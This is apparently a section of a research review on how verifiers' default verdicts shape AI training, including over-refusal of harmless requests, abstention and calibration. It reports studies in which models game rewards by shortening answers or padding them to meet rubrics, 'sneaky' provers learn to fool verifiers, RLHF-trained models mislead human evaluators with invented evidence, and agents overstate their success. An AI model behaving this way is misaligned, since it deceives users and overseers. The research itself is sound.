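If the verifier must never accept the wrong step, it has to reject each of the n steps until the expert has cleared it, which in the worst case means n − 1 false rejections. If it may make one false acceptance, it can accept every step and make at most one mistake. With 1,000 steps, the worst case is 999 false rejections under the first rule and one false acceptance under the second.

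In terms of the earlier costs c_FA and c_FR, the lowest worst-case cost that the verifier can guarantee is

min(c_FA, (n − 1) × c_FR).

Rejecting by default is therefore worthwhile only if a false acceptance is more than n − 1 times as bad as a false rejection. The earlier cost rule gives the same answer, since a randomly picked step is correct with probability (n − 1)/n.

The general theorem covers any set of candidate verifiers, one of which is right, and any permitted number k of false acceptances. It gives the smallest total number of mistakes that any deterministic learner can guarantee, which is at most on the order of n^(1/(k+1)) with n candidates. For a million candidates, ignoring constant factors, the bound is about a million mistakes if the verifier may never accept a wrong step, a thousand if it may do so once, and a hundred if it may do so twice.

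In some problems, a verifier can be strict without making more mistakes overall. For example, a verifier learning the legal moves in a river-crossing puzzle can accept only moves already confirmed as legal and learn another from each false rejection. But in a geometric example with infinitely many candidates, the number of false rejections has no limit unless the verifier is allowed enough false acceptances.

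All of these results depend on an expert correcting the verifier. A fixed verifier gets no corrections, so it can repeat the same false rejection indefinitely.

### Shorter answers with less in them

For long answers, a generator can often avoid rejection by leaving things out. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *From Refuse to Richness*, using an AI judge that labels each sentence of an answer as supported, unsupported or contradicted. The judge's instructions contain a sceptical default: "if no clear excerpt supports a factual sentence, label it unsupported". Under the strictest reward, an answer earns 1 if it has no unsupported or contradicted sentences and 0 otherwise, so omissions aren't penalised.

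Suppose each factual sentence independently has a 95% chance of passing. An answer with 16 such sentences earns the reward 44% of the time, and one with eight earns it 66% of the time. Cutting the answer in half raises the expected reward without making any sentence more reliable.

Wang and colleagues' remedy was to reward content as well. Two language models listed the points that a good answer to each question should cover, and a third merged their lists into a rubric. Required points provide up to 0.8 of the coverage score, and optional points add up to 0.2 once the answer covers all the required ones. The most balanced reward was

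0.5 × support + 0.4 × coverage + 0.1 × preference,

where support is the strict 0-or-1 score, and preference is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model. An unsupported sentence now costs half of the reward instead of all of it.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 4,000 prompts, half of them with source documents. The table shows the results for Qwen.

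| Reward | Answers fully supported | Rubric coverage | Factual sentences per answer | Win rate in creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 37.6% |
| Combined | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 29.2% |

Rewarding only factual support nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but the answers covered less. This reward also roughly halved the model's win rate in creative writing, where factual support matters little. The DeepSeek model's answers got shorter so quickly in early runs that the researchers added a penalty for very short ones. The model's coverage still fell from 36% to either 16% or 22% (the paper's tables give different figures).

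Qwen's average overstates the damage from the support-only reward. In one of the four tests it includes, the model writes biographies from memory, and coverage fell sharply there under every reward, including the one for coverage alone. FACTS Grounding, where the model answers from a document, is a cleaner comparison. There, the support-only reward cut coverage from 60% to 43% and the number of factual sentences from 9.5 to 4.6, while the combined reward raised them to 75% and 15.4.

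On the same test, 81% of answers were fully supported under the support-only reward, compared with 58% under the combined reward and 44% for the original model. But longer answers have more chances to fail. If errors were independent, these figures would mean that 95% to 97% of factual sentences passed under either reward, and about 92% in the original model. By this rough calculation, the support-only reward made sentences more reliable than the original model's, but it did better than the combined reward because its answers were shorter.

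Removing the penalty would be worse for factual work. With the coverage-only reward, fewer than one answer in ten was fully supported, and in a medical answer one invented claim can do more harm than several omissions. The combined reward still has the judge reject by default and changes only the size of the penalty for a rejected sentence.

### Refusing harmless requests

Safety training can create a similar incentive. It often leads to over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. If the verifier scores only safety, the generator can maximize its score by refusing everything, because a refusal always earns full marks, while a helpful answer to an ambiguous request may lose some.

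Developers can counter this by adding harmless prompts and rewarding helpful answers to them. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, do this to prevent a collapse into refusal, but they argue that ambiguous requests remain a problem. In their analysis, models that reason before answering often use the reasoning as a "rubber stamp" for a decision they have already made. The models rarely consider what a harmful reading would involve, and when they do, their answers tend to become less safe.

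Kim and Kumar therefore rewarded the reasoning and the final answer separately on harmful prompts, to teach the model to examine a dangerous interpretation and still end with a safe answer. They gave the reasoning a higher reward for exploring harmful ideas, up to a cap, and the final answer a higher reward for being safe. When they instead applied the sum of the two rewards to the whole response, the reasoning grew steadily more harmful and answers to harmless prompts became less helpful.

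The resulting model, SEAR-1.5B, was tested for safety by how often it resisted attacks, and for compliance by how often it answered harmless requests that look suspicious. Kim and Kumar combined the two rates into one score:

√((safety² + compliance²) / 2).

SEAR-1.5B scored 0.930. A version trained the same way, except that only the answer's safety was rewarded on harmful prompts, scored 0.892. An earlier safety-trained model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.909.

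The score is higher than a plain average for models that do well on one measure and badly on the other. A model that resisted every attack by refusing every request would get 0.707 instead of 0.5. The experiment also didn't vary how the verifier treats doubtful cases, so it cannot show how much over-refusal comes from rejecting by default.

It does suggest that developers can reduce refusals without weakening the penalty for unsafe answers. When the researchers replaced the start of the model's reasoning with harmful text, SEAR's answers scored 0.901 and 0.815 for safety on two sets of prompts, compared with 0.869 and 0.769 for the version with the simpler reward. However, the reasoning can itself contain harmful material, which a developer would have to keep from users.

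Refusing some harmless requests is still justified. If helping with a harmful request is 99 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, a model following the earlier decision rule should answer only when the request is more than 99% likely to be harmless. If 95% of ambiguous requests are harmless, the model would refuse 19 harmless ones for every harmful one. That would be the right choice if it could only answer in full or refuse. But if it can answer the harmless reading of a request and leave out anything dangerous, it can avoid many of these refusals with little downside.

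## Do generators learn to be clear or to fake certainty?

When a verifier rejects unclear outputs, a generator can increase its reward by making good work easier to check. It can also do so by making bad work look good, because the default never applies to an output that looks clearly correct. A small model with invented numbers shows when each strategy increases reward.

### An illustrative model

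Suppose an ambiguous output earns a reward of 1 under a permissive default and 0 under a sceptical one. Making a correct answer checkable lowers its reward by k, to 1 − k. Making a wrong answer look convincing lowers its reward by f, and the verifier catches the bluff with probability d, so a bluff earns 1 − d − f on average. These reductions might come from a penalty on long answers, or from correct answers that the generator spoils when it has to write in a checkable style. The table uses k = f = 0.1.

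| Output | Permissive default | Sceptical default, d = 0.5 | Sceptical default, d = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague, right or wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct and checkable | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wrong and dressed up | 0.4 or −0.05, depending on d | 0.4 | −0.05 |

Under a permissive default, the generator gets the highest reward by being vague, whether its answer is right or wrong. Under a sceptical default, it does best to make its correct answers clear, but it also gains by making wrong ones look certain whenever d < 1 − f. With f at 0.1, it gains from bluffing unless the verifier catches at least 90% of bluffs. The unravelling argument avoids this problem because Grossman's apple sellers are not allowed to lie, which corresponds to d = 1.

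A sceptical default can improve the accepted answers even when bluffing is the generator's best strategy. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are correct and the generator always maximizes its reward. A permissive verifier accepts all 100, so 60% of accepted answers are correct. A sceptical verifier with d = 0.5 accepts the 60 correct answers and 20 of the 40 bluffs, so 75% are correct. With d = 0.95, the generator stops bluffing and every accepted answer is correct. At d = 0.5, however, the 20 accepted errors look like correct answers, whereas readers can see when an answer is vague.

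Few verifiers catch 90% of errors. Even Claude Opus 4.8, one of the better judges in *OSReward*, caught slightly fewer than that, and it missed far more failures in the hard set. The agents it judged had not trained against it, so it would probably catch fewer errors from a generator trained against it.

### Training solutions that a small model can check

A checker that reads only the final answer does not penalize confusing reasoning. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, first trained a model from the GPT-4 family with such a checker on grade-school mathematics. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, included several approaches to each problem and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human checkers, who had 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less accurate at telling right solutions from wrong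 ones.

The researchers then added a second model, the verifier, which was usually a small fraction of the generator's size. They called the generator the prover and trained the two in rounds, each with two steps:

1. The verifier learned to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using problems with known answers. From the second round on, its examples included solutions by earlier provers.
2. The prover learned to convince that verifier. Its prompt gave it one of two roles: "helpful", which meant convincing the verifier with correct solutions, or "sneaky", which meant convincing it with wrong ones.

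The sneaky role produces bluffs, and the next verifier learns to catch them. In the illustrative model's terms, the training is meant to raise d each round.

The reward that worked best set a severe sceptical default by giving −1 to any solution that the verifier scored as less convincing than the average for its batch, even if the solution was correct. A solution that scored above the average received its margin over the average if it suited the prover's role, and minus that margin if it did not. Suppose the helpful prover writes a correct solution that scores 0.2 below average and a wrong one that scores 0.3 above. The correct solution receives −1 and the wrong one −0.3, so the reward favours the wrong solution.

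Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that always ranked solutions suited to the prover's role above the others. Under it, the sneaky prover did not consistently need more steps to fool the verifier in later rounds. The researchers suspect that the two roles quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to recognise errors. They had not tuned this version as carefully, so the comparison is only weak evidence for the harsher reward.

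With the harsher reward, later verifiers were harder to fool. The researchers also attacked them with new provers trained only for the sneaky role. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size. A verifier a thousandth of the prover's size remained exploitable until round 4. With a verifier a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and solutions were hard to read. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust either, possibly because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. The provers trained with it were accurate but hard to follow.

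Over the rounds, human checkers also became faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions, and by the end they could check them as easily as the original model's. They became less accurate on the sneaky prover's solutions, whose flaws had become subtler, but this second result comes from a pilot study with design problems. If it holds, a generator that learns to fool a small verifier also gets better at fooling people.

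### The accuracy cost of checkable solutions

The helpful prover solved more problems than the original model but fewer than the one trained only for correct answers. Researchers call this shortfall the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report accuracies of about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correct answers. If the difference is entirely due to the demand for checkable solutions, that demand reduced the number of correct answers by a quarter, or k = 0.25 in the illustrative model.

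Checkable writing may not have to lower accuracy. The prover worked out each problem in the same text that the verifier checked, so writing for the verifier may have interfered with solving the problem. Kim and Lee therefore divided the job between two models. A solver trains only for correct answers, and then a translator rewrites each solution in a checkable form while keeping its answer. A sneaky version of the translator argues for wrong answers, and the verifier trains on both versions' output.

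They used Llama-2-7B for the solver and translator and Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier, again on grade-school mathematics.

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The tax almost disappears, largely because the translator earns its reward only if it keeps the solver's answer, which it did 99.8% of the time. It is less clear whether the translations are easier to check. Kim and Lee saw shorter and better-structured solutions but ran no test with human readers. They also note that their version of the ordinary game did not let the prover reason before writing its proof, which may explain much of its poor score.

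The new design also has a weakness. The solver gets 43% of the problems wrong, and the translator must then write up a wrong answer. In those cases, as noted in the paper's proof, the faithful translator does the same job as the sneaky one. The reward slightly reinforces this, because when the solver is wrong, a translation that convinces the verifier more than average still loses points, but fewer than an unconvincing one. Separating solving from translating lowers k, but it also gives the system a model that specialises in presentation, so the system's safety depends even more on how many bluffs the verifier catches.

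### When approval rises and correctness does not

Unlike a fixed verifier, the verifier in these games has another round in which to learn from its mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models against fixed rewards and then asked people to judge the results.

One generator read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. A reward model scored the argument. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on human verdicts on such arguments and the other on people's general preferences between chatbot replies. The other generator wrote programs for difficult algorithmic problems and earned a reward if a program passed the two simplest tests. The researchers chose this reward because human evaluators in a pilot study mostly relied on a few simple tests of their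 own.

The evaluators had three minutes for each question and ten for each program. The table compares their verdicts on outputs from before and after training.

| Reward used in training | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' errors | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| General chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
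| Two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct than before in any of the three cases. In the first, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time after training. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it does not reflect a change in which problems the model failed. For example, the evaluators' chance of catching a wrong program fell from about 70% to 52%. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

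A sceptical default did not prevent these errors. The evaluators stated their confidence that an output was correct, and Wen and colleagues counted 50% as a rejection, so evaluators approved a wrong output only if they rated its chance of being correct at 75% or 100%. The pay also discouraged answers of 50%. For a program, 50% always earned $2, while 75% earned $4 if the guess was right and $2 if it was wrong.

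The trained models made their wrong answers more persuasive in different ways. The question-answering model argued more consistently and supported its choice with invented or selective evidence that people found believable. The programming model's faulty programs were more complex and used fewer helper functions. Evaluators struggled to follow the logic and instead relied on writing three to five tests, all of which these programs could pass. Before training, faulty programs typically failed the first test.

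A permissive default seems to explain the programming result, because passing two tests earned the full reward and readable code earned nothing extra. The result also contrasts with Zhang's, where leaky tests did little damage. But Zhang's problems were much easier, and that study measured whether programs were correct, not whether people could still judge them. A weak test suite could leave correctness unchanged while making errors harder to find.

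Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, using the full set of tests or the verified answers. Those models improved at the tasks, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. This suggests that errors in the imperfect rewards were the cause, and that reinforcement learning itself is unlikely to have been.

Automated verifiers have the same problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that trained a generator against a reward model that scores individual reasoning steps. When the researchers rephrased the generator's responses, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, which means much of the gain had come from wording. Gupta and Joshi also cite work from March 2026 in which generators trained against AI judges learned to produce outputs that deceived a stronger judge as well.

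### The price of honest doubt

An answer such as "I'm not sure, but the first prime number after 50 is 53" is hedged but specific. A judge with an answer key can check it as easily as a plain answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that tests whether AI judges grade hedged answers as reliably as plain ones. The researchers took answers that people had marked as right or wrong and added expressions of confidence or doubt without changing the content. Five judges then compared each answer with the reference answer. The table shows the results for answers that GPT-4 wrote.

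| Judge | Correct accepted, plain | Correct accepted, confident | Correct accepted, hedged | Wrong accepted, plain | Wrong accepted, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 8.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 11.4% |

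GPT-4o rejected about one in four correct answers when they were hedged, compared with one in fourteen when they were plain. It also accepted fewer wrong answers when they were hedged, but this improvement was smaller, so its Youden's J (the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the rate for wrong ones) fell from 0.75 to 0.62. A generator in training would get more reward from this judge by leaving out the hedge, whether its answer was right or wrong.

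The effect varied with the judge and with the system that wrote the answers. GPT-4-turbo accepted hedged answers slightly more often than plain ones, and Llama-3-70B lost only three points on correct answers. On answers from a second system, GPT-4o's drop was 6.6 points instead of 19. All five judges date from 2023 or 2024, so current judges may behave differently.

Human judges did not share the bias. Nine of them marked a sample of 100 answers, with three judges assigned to each style of wording, and their accuracy was 87.3% for plain answers and 87.0% for hedged ones.

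The penalty for hedging can be larger when a judge picks the better of two responses. Llama-3-70B, which barely reacted to hedges when it had a reference answer, preferred GPT-4o's responses to GPT-3.5-turbo's 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's responses, this fell to 22.8%. Without a reference answer, the judge may have treated the hedges as evidence about quality. That is sometimes reasonable, because a calibrated model hedges more when it is wrong. But the researchers added these hedges whether or not the response was correct, so they were not evidence of correctness.

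Confident phrases did not score higher than plain statements in EMBER, and an earlier study of a reward model found the same. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) used a public reward model to score replies to questions such as "What is the capital of X?". Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Training against such a verifier would therefore teach a generator to omit expressions of doubt rather than add expressions of certainty.

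Readers rely on an answer that expresses no doubt about as much as on one that expresses confidence. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, participants saw only the opening words of an AI's reply to a trivia question and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on replies with plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on those with confident ones. When the opening was hedged, they looked the answer up about 90% of the time.

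A second experiment suggests that false confidence does more lasting harm than needless doubt. In the first 20 rounds, some participants saw five confident errors, and others saw five correct answers with needless hedges. The AI's wording was reliable from then on. In those later rounds, participants who had seen the needless hedges chose correctly 98% of the time, compared with 86% for those who had seen the confident errors.

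Zhou and colleagues traced the reward model's bias to the human preferences it had learned from. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that people had rejected and 4.47% of those they had chosen. The human judges in EMBER were unbiased, but the two findings don't conflict, because those judges were checking answers against a reference, while the annotators were choosing the text they preferred. The difference between rejected and chosen texts is small, so it may not account for the reward model's whole penalty.

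Sometimes developers penalise hedging on purpose. *Beacon* (2025), which studies sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user), includes a prompt instructing an AI evaluator to penalise evasive answers. Evasiveness is a real fault, and the prompt specifies a stance that is "clear, justified, and confident", but the evaluator must ultimately choose the response with "the strongest conviction". If it cannot tell whether a stance is justified, it may judge by conviction alone. The risk may be greater when a model learns from its own judgments, as in *Kimi K2* (2025), which combined checkable rewards with the model's own rubric-based critiques of its outputs. If such a model prefers assertive answers, its training could reinforce that preference.

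### Credit for what an answer only suggests

Medical questions often have no single correct answer, so a judge may check whether a response meets the criteria in a rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on medical and science questions. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge marked as met. For each subject, they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models from different companies provided reference verdicts but were not used in training.

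Every 25 steps, the researchers measured what share of the judge's newly credited criteria all three reference models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. These figures may understate how often the judge was wrong, because a credit counted as wrong only if all three reference models rejected it. Each combination of judge and subject had one training run, although larger generators showed the same rise with the weak judge in medicine.

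The judges had a sceptical instruction to mark a criterion with several parts as met only if the answer satisfied all of them. Yet 36% of the wrong credits went to answers that satisfied only some parts. Another 35% went to answers that left content unstated or unsupported, which the judge filled in. The rest went to answers on the right topic that made a different or less specific claim. In each case the judge gave the answer the benefit of the doubt, despite its instructions.

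The mix of errors hardly changed during training and was nearly the same for both judges. The generator seems to have produced more of the near misses that judges already accepted, rather than finding a new way to fool them. But training widened the gap between the judges. The weak judge wrongly credited about two to four times as many criteria as the stronger one on the untrained model's answers, and about seven times as many during training, although the two counts use slightly different definitions.

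Scores on HealthBench, an independent medical benchmark, confirmed that the extra credit did not reflect better answers. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that requires no second judge. They had the model write answers while it could see the rubric, then measured the probability it assigned to the same answers without the rubric. The gap between the probabilities with and without the rubric shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the reference models' scores, while the training reward kept rising.

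Even the stronger judge could not penalise faults that the rubric left out. The reference models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the medical questions when they compared answers using the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

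A likely reason is that about 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% went to checking whether claims were true or the answer avoided something undesirable. In the illustrative model, d is zero for any fault that no criterion covers. This makes the rubric similar to the coverage-only reward in *From Refuse to Richness*, which produced long answers with many unsupported claims.

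### Why catching bluffs is not enough

These experiments suggest that a generator is more likely to learn clarity when the verifier can catch its bluffs. Retraining the verifier on the prover's own bluffs made it harder to fool, and rewarding true correctness produced fewer misleading errors than rewarding approval. Gupta and Joshi report a rough threshold from another study, in which judges that were at most 81% accurate left a generator worse than it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. This doesn't confirm the 90% in the illustrative model, because overall accuracy is not the same as d, but it suggests that a moderately accurate judge can be too weak to train on.

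Better detection does less about honest uncertainty. The illustrative model assumes that the generator knows whether its answer is right. Suppose it knows only that the answer has a probability p of being right, and that hedging earns 0, like any other unclear output. With k and f at 0.1 and d at 0.95, a firm statement earns 0.9 if the answer is right and −0.05 on average if it is wrong. Stating it firmly therefore pays when

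0.9p − 0.05(1 − p) > 0, which gives p > 0.053.

A generator that is 90% sure its answer is wrong still gets more reward for stating it firmly than for admitting doubt. Even if the verifier catches every error, the generator gets more reward for a firm answer whenever it is more than 10% sure the answer is right.

Current agents overstate their success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents estimated their chance of success after finishing a task. In the most extreme case, Gemini's estimates averaged 77% when only 22% of the attempts had succeeded. Asking agents to look for bugs in the work tended to give the best-calibrated estimates, though these were still too high. The experiment does not show that training rewards caused the overconfidence. But training with even an excellent verifier does little to encourage generators to express doubt unless developers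 also reward hedging or abstaining.

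## What happens when the generator is allowed to say "I don't know"?

"I don't know" is neither right nor wrong, so a grader with only two verdicts needs a default for it. If the grader counts it as an error, an unsure generator loses nothing by guessing, because a wrong guess also scores zero and a correct one earns full marks. A random date given as a stranger's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever probability the generator assigns to each answer.

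### When an answer is worth the risk

Developers can change this by making a wrong answer score worse than an abstention. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ. If the generator's answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average. Answering therefore beats abstaining when

p − λ(1 − p) > 0, which gives p > λ / (1 + λ).

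| λ | Answer only if confidence exceeds | Average score of an answer that is 60% likely to be right | Average score of an answer that is 95% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | 0.50 |

This is the earlier cost rule for verifiers, applied to the generator. A wrong answer costs λ, and withholding a correct one costs 1.

### Benchmarks that pay for guessing

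Kalai and colleagues checked how ten popular benchmarks treat abstention. Nine of them, including Humanity's Last Exam and the software-repair test SWE-bench, mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has an AI judge score answers from 1 to 10, and its rubric suggests that an abstention could score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts.

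Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a special test for invented facts cannot remove the incentive to guess, because a model that guesses will still beat an otherwise identical honest model on all the other tests. They would keep the existing benchmarks but state a confidence target in the instructions, such as telling the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident because each error loses 9 points. Some human exams, such as India's JEE, have used similar penalties. If the instructions don't state the penalty, no single model can score best under every possible penalty unless it is always right. Their argument is about incentives, and they do not test how much benchmark scoring has affected training.

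SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, counts errors and abstentions separately. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports results for two of the company's models from that year. The last two columns show scores under the rule above, in points per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |
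| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but the more cautious model scores higher when λ, the penalty for a wrong answer, is above about 0.04. Only 46% of the cautious model's answers were right, so at λ = 1 even it scores lower than a model that never answers.

### Training with a third reward value

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the reward separates errors from abstentions. It trained the same models with GRPO twice, once with each of two rewards. The first gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. The second gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error.

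If a group has two responses, one wrong and one an abstention, both earn −1 under the two-valued reward, so neither is above average and the generator learns nothing. Under the three-valued reward, the abstention scores above the average and becomes more likely. The table shows the averages for Llama-3.1-8B on four sets of factual questions.

| Reward | Source documents | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
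|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | No | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Two-valued | No | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Three-valued | No | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| None (original model) | Yes | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Two-valued | Yes | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-valued | Yes | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The two-valued reward eliminated abstention. The three-valued reward cut errors by more than half, though the model gave 6 to 8 fewer correct answers per 100 questions than under the two-valued reward. The model also didn't fully learn the 50% threshold that λ = 1 implies. On the hardest question set, without documents, it answered 8.2% of the questions correctly and 16.0% incorrectly, so it would have scored better by abstaining on all of them.

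*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) instead varied the reward for abstaining while training two small models on four-option medical questions. A correct answer earned +1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" r, so answering had the higher expected reward when the model's probability p of being correct exceeded (1 + r)/2.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Threshold | Granite 2B: right | Granite 2B: abstained | Qwen3 4B: right | Qwen3 4B: abstained |
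|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 0% | 60.6% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0% | 78% | 55.7% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 41% |

Neither model abstained in the first row, where abstaining is no better than a blind guess, which is right 25% of the time. The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little, but the same reward clearly affected the two models very differently.

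On open-ended mathematics, reinforcement learning alone did not teach the Granite model to abstain. Before reinforcement learning, the model said "I don't know" in only 0.03% of its answers, so there were almost no abstentions to reward. When Jha and colleagues added an earlier round of training on examples with 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know", the model learned to abstain on 39% of the questions but answered fewer correctly.

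### Raising the penalty

Telling a model that wrong answers are penalized may have little effect if its training rewarded guessing. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models of the time that they would lose between 1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, even with error rates above 10%.

The researchers then trained separate models with different penalties. These are the results for Qwen3.5-4B on difficult math problems, with some figures calculated from the others.

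| λ in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

A penalty of 1 removed almost half of the errors and lowered the share of correct answers by one point. Raising the penalty to 10 lowered the error rate by another 3.5 points but lowered the share of correct answers by about 25 points. That increase is worthwhile only if an error is more than seven times as bad as withholding a correct answer.

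On logic puzzles, a smaller model trained with λ = 1 abstained on about 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% of the hard ones, and its errors fell from 15% to below 2%. When Mohamadi and colleagues asked it the same question again after each abstention, its accuracy rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. With λ = 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles for a time before it recovered, and with λ = 20 it abstained on everything.

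### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

Some questions have no right answer. If a dog's prescription is 5 mg per kilogram and the owner doesn't mention its weight, nobody can work out the dose. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models from 2024 and 2025 on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. They made some of the questions by deleting necessary information from mathematics and science problems.

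Two models fine-tuned for reasoning abstained 24% less, on average, than the models they were built from. They were worse at abstaining even on mathematics and science questions, where they often made up information the question had left out. Letting one of them reason for longer improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

Another model family, Tülu 3, has a public version from each stage of training, which helps to locate the cause. Abstention generally improved in the earlier stages and then declined after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. This fits the argument about incentives, although it doesn't separate the reward's effect from that of the stage's other features.

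The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a question but then gave a definite answer. Kirichenko and colleagues improved abstention with a prompt describing when to abstain. The AI judge that identified abstentions matched human labels 88% of the time, which adds some noise to all these figures.

### Verifier errors move the threshold

The thresholds above assume that the grader is always right. With a false-acceptance rate ρ+ and a false-rejection rate ρ−, the average rewards become

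wrong answer: ρ+ − λ(1 − ρ+), and correct answer: (1 − ρ−) − λρ−.

Suppose λ is 1 and the verifier wrongly accepts 30% of bad answers but rejects no good ones. The average penalty for a wrong answer then falls from 1 to 0.4, and the confidence needed to answer falls from 50% to about 29%. A permissive default can therefore bring back some of the guessing that the penalty was meant to prevent.

False rejections do more damage when the penalty is large. With λ at 9 and a false-rejection rate of 10%, a correct answer has an expected reward of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, so the generator gains nothing by answering even when it is certain. In general, the expected reward for a correct answer is positive only if ρ− is below 1/(1 + λ). The rule-based checker described earlier rejected 10.4% of correct mathematics answers, which is above the 10% limit at λ = 9. A developer who combines a sceptical default with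 a heavy penalty may teach the generator to always say "I don't know".

### How a generator stops answering altogether

A generator can learn to abstain on everything even when the verifier makes no mistakes. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, call this the "abstention trap". It develops as follows with rewards of +1, 0 and −1:

1. Early in training, many groups contain wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answer. In a group of eight with six wrong answers and two abstentions, GRPO gives each abstention a score of +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58.
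2. The update makes abstaining more likely. Because the generator uses the same weights for every question, it may also start to abstain on questions it could answer.
3. Correct answers then appear in fewer groups, so fewer updates favour answering.
4. Eventually all eight responses abstain. They all earn 0, and a group with identical rewards teaches the generator nothing.

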